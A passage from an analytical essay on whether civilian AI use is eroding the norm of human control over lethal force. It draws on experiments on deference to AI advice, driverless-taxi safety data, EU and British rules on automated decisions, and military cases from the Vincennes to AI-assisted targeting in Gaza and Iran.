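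The experiment compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that individuals move along this curve as they learn. If they did, the spread of AI would first make people lean on it more and later make them more careful. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale whose highest scores were around 0.9, so the careful end of the curve depends on relatively few people, some of whom could write code. Ten years of daily chatbot use won't necessarily make someone resemble a programmer. Changing an answer also wasn't always a mistake, because the suggestion was often right.

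Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. They analysed the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's suggestion against the picture. When the suggestion was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for other differences. The two groups rejected correct suggestions at almost the same rate, cadets in about 44 per cent of all the trials analysed and civilians in about 45 per cent.

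The cadets knew more about AI and used it more, but background in AI didn't predict who followed bad advice once the analysis controlled for who was a cadet. The analysis looked for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed one that rose and then fell as background in AI increased. Military training may explain the cadets' caution, but so may selection, since West Point doesn't admit people at random. The timing may also matter, because the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. If training is the reason, armies can counteract habits recruits bring from civilian life.

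Another study of future officers is less reassuring. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, described it in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In October 2023 he asked nearly a hundred senior officers how far they would trust various AI-enabled military systems, and their trust dropped sharply when a system used lethal force autonomously. A month later he asked the same questions of nearly 500 cadets training at other American universities. The cadets, who had grown up with digital technology, trusted the systems more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a system that misidentified more targets, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission.

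This could reflect comfort with AI carried over from civilian life among the people who will command such systems in twenty years. It could also reflect inexperience, since the senior officers have had decades to learn what goes wrong in military operations. The West Point cadets' better results don't contradict Lushenko's findings, because he asked people what they would trust, while the aircraft test recorded what they did.

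### Why differences between people don't predict change

Even a strong link between liking civilian AI and accepting autonomous weapons wouldn't show that the spread of civilian AI will increase support for the weapons. Suppose a town has 30 technology enthusiasts and 70 sceptics, and half the enthusiasts and a fifth of the sceptics support autonomous weapons, which makes 29 supporters. At first only the enthusiasts use AI, so a survey finds 50 per cent support among users and 20 per cent among everyone else. The gap arises because the people who took up AI first were already more likely to support the weapons. Then employers bring AI into every workplace, and the sceptics have to use it too. If nobody's opinion of the weapons changes, the town has more than three times as many users but still has 29 supporters.

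A survey that compares people who use driverless taxis with people who don't can just as easily miss a real effect. The taxis might make the whole town more relaxed about machines, including people who never ride in one. Support for autonomous weapons could then rise by ten points in both groups, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

Cause can also run backwards. Someone who admires high-tech weapons may think better of AI because armies use it.

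Repeated polls avoid some of these problems but have been too irregular to help. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults, taken when chatbots were already commonplace. It found that 49 per cent favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, while 21 per cent favoured deployment. That 21 per cent does not show a decline from the 31 per cent who supported autonomous weapons in 2020, because the later poll offered a middle option. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* mentions a 2024 survey in Japan that found growing acceptance of autonomous military technology.

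### A study that could settle it

The 2018 and 2020 surveys had different respondents, so they can't show whether any individual changed their mind. In a panel study, researchers would question the same people every six months or so for several years. They would record how much AI each person uses, ideally from device data rather than memory, and what that person thinks of it. They would also ask about an autonomous weapon that attacks people, using the same wording each time. They could then check whether people whose AI use grew became more accepting of the weapon than others in the same country over the same period. That comparison would remove the effect of a new war or a Chinese weapons programme, provided it shifted everyone's opinion about equally.

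The panel should also ask how often respondents expect machines and soldiers to hit the wrong person, and whether killing by machine is wrong even if it is accurate. People who come to trust the technology might change only their first answer. If they also became less likely to say that accurate killing by machine is wrong, the norm would be weakening.

Even with a panel, something else, such as a new job at a technology company, could change both a person's use of AI and their view of weapons. To rule this out, researchers could run an experiment. They could recruit people who rarely use AI, give a random half of them a free assistant or free rides in driverless taxis for a year, and later ask everyone about weapons in what looks like an unrelated survey.

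Such an experiment would have to be large. If 30 per cent of the control group supported autonomous weapons, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 35 per cent. If only half the people offered the assistant used it, the average difference would shrink to 2.5 points and each group would need about 5,400 people. Measuring everyone's opinions beforehand would reduce these numbers.

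The experiment would still miss changes that affect users and non-users alike. To detect these, researchers could repeatedly survey towns where driverless taxis arrive in different years and see whether opinion shifts after each arrival. They would need some new respondents in every round, because people repeatedly asked about autonomous weapons may start reading about them.

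## What civilian life already leaves to machines, and what the law still reserves for people

Driverless taxis have spread through American cities since 2020, and their history shows how companies, courts and the public react when a machine takes over a task that can kill. At first a trained employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. Waymo, a sister company of Google, launched a public service without that safety driver in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. Those dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

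### Taking out the driver

Removing the driver is now a routine step in bringing robotaxis to a new city. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon take its specialists out of the cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with its own employees as the first passengers. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that by September the public could ride in three of those cities, which brought the total to 14 cities. In Nashville, thirteen-year-olds can now ride alone if a parent has linked their accounts.

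People still help Waymo's cars remotely. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state regulator data showing that the company gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. Over that quarter, remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides. They give the software information about a confusing scene, and it continues driving. The human role has shrunk from watching the road constantly to helping occasionally.

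Driverless cars have a good crash record. IIHS researchers compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates. Waymo's own published comparison covers 271 million miles up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers | Difference |
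|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The IIHS result rests on only 64 driverless crashes and varies by city. Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's figures leave out freeways, and even 271 million miles are too few to compare deaths separately. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the car was empty in 52 per cent of driverless crashes, and that this explains about 42 per cent of the gap between machines and people in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo answers that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by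 82 per cent.

Altogether this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less than the average driver on the streets where they operate. The evidence doesn't cover rival companies, because they don't publish how far their cars drive.

### Opinion after exposure and accidents

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll, found that 61 per cent of Americans picked a car driven by an average person as the safer ride, while 11 per cent picked a driverless one. In a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71 per cent said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 5 per cent had ever ridden in one.

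Accidents have shifted public opinion on self-driving cars. The motoring club AAA found in late 2017 that 63 per cent of American drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. By the following spring, after several well-publicised crashes, the figure had risen to 73 per cent, Hawkins reported in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*. In 2025, after seven more years of improving technology, it was back to about six in ten, close to its 2017 level, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025).

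Exposure to driverless cars has reassured people less than the industry hoped. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with driverless taxis fell over those six years, while comfort with automated trains rose. Drivers came to prefer systems that steer and brake but require a person to keep watching. Los Angeles County has had driverless taxis since 2023, yet MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most residents doubted their safety and only 5 per cent had recently used one. Riding in the cars may change more minds than seeing them on the road, but these surveys didn't question the same people before and after a first ride.

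People also hold machines to a different standard than human drivers, who rarely prompt calls for a public vote when they kill a pet. Animal deaths involving Waymo cars led to local protests, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, and a San Francisco supervisor urged California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars could operate in their communities.

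Waymo expanded its driverless taxi service while most people remained uneasy, because it needed only permission from regulators and enough willing customers. If driverless taxis are a guide, practice can change a lot before public opinion does, and armed forces need even less public consent to change how they work.

### Who took the blame in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict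 that she would cross the car's path. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while the software drove, and had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. A county attorney decided in 2019 that Uber had no criminal liability. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

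In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish drew the idea partly from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner, in which operators had to make sense of confusing automated systems within minutes.

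Vasquez neglected her job and deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly. IIHS notes that supervising automation is monotonous, which tires people's attention, and that many drivers trust such systems too much. A company that relies on someone to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving should expect lapses.

When a car drives itself, someone other than a human driver has to be held responsible for how it drives. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise's chief executive resigned within weeks, and General Motors later stopped funding its driverless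 taxis. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 explicitly assigns responsibility in a similar way. While an authorised self-driving feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, and the company that obtained the authorisation is responsible instead.

These cases complicate the argument that a human must decide so that someone is responsible. Keeping a person involved can make it harder to place responsibility fairly, and an officer who has ninety seconds to approve a target could end up in Vasquez's position. But removing the officer wouldn't reproduce what happened to Cruise, because Cruise faced an outside regulator that could take away its licence, while an army usually investigates itself.

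### When the human needs defending

A safety record like Waymo's shifts the burden of justification. In 2018 a company that wanted to remove the safety driver had to explain why that was acceptable, but today a city that insists on a driver has to explain why it would accept more injuries. In *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while tolerating human drivers whose crashes kill more than 36,000 Americans a year, and calls for "progress, not perfection" as the standard. Waymo cites modelling by RAND, which found that waiting for near-perfect cars would lead to more deaths than deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers early.

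The same shift has begun in medicine. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a trial of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used software to sort the scans by risk and gave most of them to one radiologist instead of two. The clinics found at least as many cancers with 44 per cent less reading.

Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human-driver benchmark far too low, since the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Better roads or a sober, attentive driver might be a fairer comparison. The argument also doesn't always win in politics. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human safety operator in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed them.

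The reasoning assumes that people agree on what counts as a bad outcome, that someone measures how often machines and humans cause it, and that the human adds nothing of value beyond the outcome. All three assumptions are fairly safe for a taxi ride, where hardly any passenger thinks a human driver makes a fatal crash more dignified.

### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, applied this reasoning to weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers, even if imperfectly. He cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to needlessly hitting civilians or damaging their property.

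A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence about the target. It has no anger or wish for revenge. People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already expect, and Arkin thinks software could avoid this. He designed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the targeting software and the trigger. It blocks every attack unless the mission's orders require it and no rule in the program's memory forbids it. Arkin has also supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet this standard.

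The most common reply is that driving aims to avoid harm and an attack aims to cause it. Everyone counts a crash as a failure, whoever it injures. A strike that kills three fighters is a success, but the same strike is a disaster if the three were farmers, and the two sides will often disagree about which they were. Pedestrians seldom try to trick a self-driving taxi, but an enemy has every reason to fool a weapon, for example by making fighters look like farmers, so last month's error rate may not hold next month.

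This doesn't fully refute Arkin, because an attacker also has a duty to avoid killing civilians, and a machine might do that better. But proving it would require a record that no battlefield has produced. To compare Waymo with human drivers, IIHS relied on a federal order that requires companies to report crashes, mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily, and researchers who read the crash reports. They discarded about a quarter of the reports as irrelevant and still had to estimate which of the rest a human would have reported.

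Researchers comparing the two kinds of strike would find it harder to get reliable, comparable data than to find enough cases. Suppose strikes approved by people wrongly hit civilians 10 per cent of the time and strikes chosen by machines 5 per cent. Researchers would need roughly 430 strikes of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and a large war supplies that many quickly. But the army would also have to disclose every strike, someone independent would have to establish who had died, and both kinds of strike would have to take place in similar conditions. If commanders sent the machines to open desert and kept human approval for towns, the machines would look safer even if they were worse.

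A lower error rate wouldn't guarantee fewer dead civilians either. If machines made half as many mistakes per strike but were so cheap that the army launched three times as many strikes, the number of mistakes would rise by half.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers supports a more modest proposal at least as well. Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz have argued for weapons that recognise protected objects, such as hospitals or anything with a Red Cross marking, and abort attacks on them. Such a weapon can stop an attack that a person has ordered but cannot start one. It could prevent some of the crimes that trouble Arkin while leaving the decision to kill with a human.

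So the case for letting machines choose targets still depends on a condition that nobody has shown to hold. The survey experiment with two drones suggests that the case could persuade people anyway.

### Rights to a human decision

While machines were taking over driving, lawmakers were giving people new rights against automated decisions. These rights had a precedent in a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality.

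The best-known version is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract makes such a decision necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

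An organisation can easily get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" at the end of the process. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, and a bank had turned a woman down after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the result, because the agency would say it hadn't decided and the bank often couldn't explain the score.

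The SCHUFA reasoning closely fits decision-support systems in war. If officers approve nearly everything the software recommends, the recommendation counts as the decision under the court's test, regardless of who formally approves it. The ruling does not govern targeting, but it shows that a court can look past formal approval and examine what determined the outcome.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit and policing, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much, override that output and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive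 this for the police and border authorities.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. A postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 will cover an employer's software for ranking job applicants but not an army's software for ranking people to attack.

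American law has moved in the same direction in places. Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, even if the insurer uses AI. Public opinion supports the principle. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found them fairly open to AI in medicine as long as a human reviews its work. They were least willing to let it decide insurance claims.

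Some of these rights are already getting weaker, as the shift in the burden of proof appears in legislation. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on solely automated decisions with permission to make them, provided that people can get a human to review the result afterwards. The permission does not cover decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records. The European Commission's November 2025 proposals would also loosen Article 22 by letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

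### Oversight that people can't perform

Even a strong right to a human decision is worth little if the human can't do the job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, reviewed 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Nearly all assumed that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

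Green found that the evidence mostly contradicts this assumption. People often defer to automated advice, and when they override it, they often make the result less accurate and sometimes more racially biased. In his earlier experiments with Yiling Chen, participants who predicted criminal defendants' behaviour with an algorithm's help couldn't reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own.

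The same problem occurs in real institutions. When Poland used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, clerks changed the result in fewer than one case in a hundred. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A low rate of corrections could mean that the software is nearly always right, but a doctor cannot check a claim in 1.2 seconds.

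Green's larger objection is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt software it shouldn't trust, point to the official who signs off on it, and blame that official when something goes wrong. The policy thus makes the official what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable for the task and that people can actually oversee it in the way the policy assumes. The public would also get to review that evidence before the system was used.

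Human oversight sometimes works. The Swedish radiologists and their software probably did better together than either would have alone, and the radiologists had training, time and a clear picture to examine. Green argues that an agency should have to show that such conditions exist, which most of the policies he read didn't require.

### Support for the norm, or training in nominal oversight

Civilian law could support the norm on weapons by preserving the idea that people should make some decisions themselves. It would seem odd for a government to guarantee a human decision about a loan but not about killing someone. Campaigners can use that comparison, and it probably helps protect the weak claim that humans must remain responsible.

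Civilian rules seem more likely to harm the strong claim, the one about each attack. Most of them require only that a person could in principle step in, and the organisations that apply them rarely check whether that person ever does. People who have learned at work that "human oversight" means approving a list may not object when an army uses the phrase in the same way. This is a judgement about what is likely, since there is no direct evidence yet that the habit has spread from offices to armed forces, which have developed their own problems with oversight.

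The main civilian safeguard is also poorly suited to weapons. Lawmakers increasingly let the machine decide first and give people a right to human review afterwards. That can work for a loan, because the bank can reverse its refusal. A killing by a loitering munition can't be reversed, so a military version of the rule has to require human judgment before the attack.

Armies could usefully borrow two ideas from civilian law. The SCHUFA test is whether a recommendation determines the outcome, and an army could apply it by recording how often officers reject the software's targets and how long they take to decide. To meet Green's demand for evidence, an army could insert known errors, such as a school marked as a barracks, into a realistic exercise and count how many the officers catch. If they missed most of them, the army would learn that human approval was only nominal before it fielded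 the system and put lives at risk.

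## What militaries already leave to machines

Armies rarely publish how often their officers catch a machine's mistakes, so outsiders learn about human control mostly from accident inquiries, leaks and manufacturers' brochures. People who cite this evidence often treat three separate claims as one: that a machine selected the target, that a person approved the attack without really reviewing it, and that nobody objected. Machine selection and careless approval can both happen while the norm remains strong, just as theft can be common in a country where everyone thinks stealing is wrong. Of the three, only the absence of objections is direct evidence that the norm is eroding, and only if people knew what was happening.

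### Air defences that fire by themselves

Guns that shoot down missiles in the last seconds before impact have been in service since about 1980. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines 28 air-defence systems, including such guns, that at least sixty states have operated. In manual mode, a person approves each launch. In automatic mode, the system finds, ranks and fires at whatever fits its settings, while an operator watches and can stop it. Several short-range systems in automatic mode reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it. The longer-range Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

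As engineers automated more of the work, the operator's job shrank from finding and following targets to supervising the system and vetoing its mistakes. Bode and Watts call this remaining role "minimal but impossibly complex". Someone who has had almost nothing to do for hours must notice a rare error, understand why the software made it and overrule it within seconds. They argue that human control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around them, and can check its output against other sources.

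Official descriptions of the human operator's job have changed much less than the job itself. In 2014 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told Parliament that a human authorises every weapon release in British operations, even from the Phalanx, a gun that finds its own targets. Since 1987 American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile-defence system such as the Patriot uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, wrote that in practice the rule may require little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

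### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. An Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship the year before, and the Navy had since given captains more freedom to fire first. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter and warned it on channels its pilot was probably not monitoring. They fired four minutes after it appeared on their radar.

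The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number. The old number now belonged to an American plane landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked it up would have seen a descending aircraft. The frigate USS Sides, which had no Aegis, received the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the airliner wasn't behaving like a fighter.

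A person, not a machine, selected the airliner as a target, so the Vincennes case is better evidence that a human decision can involve little judgment when the person has four minutes to decide and relies on unchecked information.

On 24 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the battery's software had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the classification rules covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the officer who decided was 22 and had just finished training. The US Army had become so confident in the Patriot's automatic mode that it had cut training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. On 2 April, Patriots also shot down a US Navy F-18. The two incidents killed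 three airmen and were two of the system's eleven engagements in the war.

Bode and Watts chose these cases because they went wrong, so the cases can't show how often operators stop a bad shot in time. The cases do show that the armed forces took the failures seriously. The Navy spent seven years studying how crews use Aegis and redesigned its displays. After the Patriot shootdowns, crews had to get permission from Air Force controllers before firing. Hawley thought this was slow enough to take the system "out of the fight" against ballistic missiles. But Bode and Watts found no wider rethink of whether to keep automating air defences, and later upgrades made the operator's job even harder.

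### Why so few people objected

Bode and Watts see the lack of protest as tacit acceptance. But the human role shrank through a long series of software updates, so there was never a single decision to protest against. After accidents, attention usually went to the operators' errors. Diplomats in Geneva mostly discussed future weapons, and much of what existing weapons can do is secret.

In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that two of these systems, the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they fire at munitions, work in fairly controlled surroundings and let a human override them. Since a group strongly opposed to autonomous weapons checked these systems against its own standard, the norm doesn't seem to be eroding unnoticed. However, the group accepted an override as control even though the operator may have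 only seconds to use it. A government could cite that precedent when defending a weapon that targets people.

Some soldiers also think defending against missiles is different from hunting people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a 2009 battle in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters, so he authorised fire. It hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse a sensor. In close combat, he doesn't believe software can judge whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

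Ramos's own mistake could also be used to argue for machines. He accepts that software might have prevented it by flagging contradictions in his information, but he objects to letting software make the decision.

People have tolerated guns that automatically shoot at missiles for decades, but this is weak evidence that they will tolerate machines that hunt soldiers. Missiles and people are different targets, even though software can confuse them, as it did in 2003 when a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members.

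### Drones that finish the attack alone

Both armies in Ukraine use small attack drones to hunt soldiers, and jamming gives them a reason to let software take over part of the attack. The pilot often loses the video link in the last few hundred metres, and an ordinary drone then usually misses.

With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target, say a truck, on her screen while she can still see it. A small computer on the drone stores the truck's appearance, looks for the same pattern in each new camera frame and steers towards it. The drone can then finish the attack without a link to the pilot.

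This drone isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the truck as its target. But if the link is lost and a child runs into the road, nobody can turn the drone away. The drone would be autonomous if it chose its own targets, and that may require only a software change.

In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that terminal guidance and similar software could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the middle of each range, an army would need one or two drones per hit instead of six or seven. These are estimates, not results from a controlled test, but even half that improvement would make the software attractive. In 2024 only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought were AI-enhanced. The scale has grown since then. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits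 by the end of the year.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a later, less favourable estimate. It quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who says automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The two estimates may concern different tasks, since following a truck that a person has already marked is easier than recognising one under a camouflage net. If so, the software works best at following marked targets, which is the part of the attack that raises the fewest objections.

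There is much less proof that drones have chosen and attacked people by themselves. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya, apparently without direct human control. Bode and colleagues explain that it is difficult to verify whether the drones chose their own targets, and the head of the company that makes them said they can't attack unless an operator pushes a button. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had made a few attacks without a human operator. Those drones were built mainly to find vehicles, and no outsider confirmed the claim.

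Researchers give seemingly contradictory accounts of autonomous weapons because they define them differently. The 2025 book *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* calls fully autonomous weapons, meaning those completely beyond human control, largely "a conceptual possibility rather than an actual military reality". Watts, who counts any weapon that automates part of the job, told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that weapons with autonomous functions were already in widespread use. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* says that people usually approve a loitering munition's attacks, but that some of these weapons appear able to attack without approval. The ability to attack without human approval therefore probably exists, but its use against people remains unproven.

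### Twenty seconds in Gaza

With decision-support systems, the human role depends on how carefully people check the recommendations. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on an Israeli program called Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call. His main sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

Israeli intelligence officers said the army's Lavender program rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army's own sample had already shown that the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, as many as 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

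Officers might hurry because there are so many names. One person spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would need about 206 hours, or more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes a name.

The Israeli military rejected the report. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides could be telling the truth about review times, since an army can require a careful examination that its officers skip when they are busy. But they contradict each other about what Lavender does, and the public has no records to check their accounts against.

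The public reaction is easier to establish than the facts. Two days after the report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was deeply troubled by it and that life-and-death decisions should not be left to "the cold calculation of algorithms". The Israeli military didn't argue that 20 seconds was long enough, or that a program could choose as well as an officer. Finnemore and Sikkink test for a norm by looking at how people justify what they do, and by that test the norm still had force in 2024.

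### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States relied on Maven, Palantir's decision-support system, in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. On the first day, that was on average at least one target every 86 seconds. Officers may have had more time than that to consider each target, because many people were working at once and planners had probably prepared some targets before the war.

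Strikes on the first day hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles struck the school and that 157 people died, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials put the death toll at 175 or more.

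The school building had once been part of the military base next door. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that a preliminary inquiry in March found the United States responsible for the strike. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had based the target's coordinates on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The article adds that investigators didn't know why nobody had double-checked the data.

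Later reports describe several missed chances to catch the error. An analyst recorded in 2019 that the building was a school, but the note never reached the targeting database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The Pentagon's software for preparing targets also contained alerts about old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

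Sources disagree about how much the software contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. By the autumn, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review had told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for attack and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the article, which lists reliance on Maven as one of three factors, alongside old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

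These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Military records already listed the site as an Iranian military facility, so Maven seems to have passed on an old error rather than made a new one. Saying only that a machine chose the school is therefore misleading. The evidence is stronger that people approved the target without real review. Maven made that easier by cutting the work on target lists from hours to minutes, but a slower process might also have failed. Semafor notes that reviewers working from the outdated records would have had little reason to doubt them. By Bode and Watts's standard, those reviewers lacked a second source to check the recommendation against.

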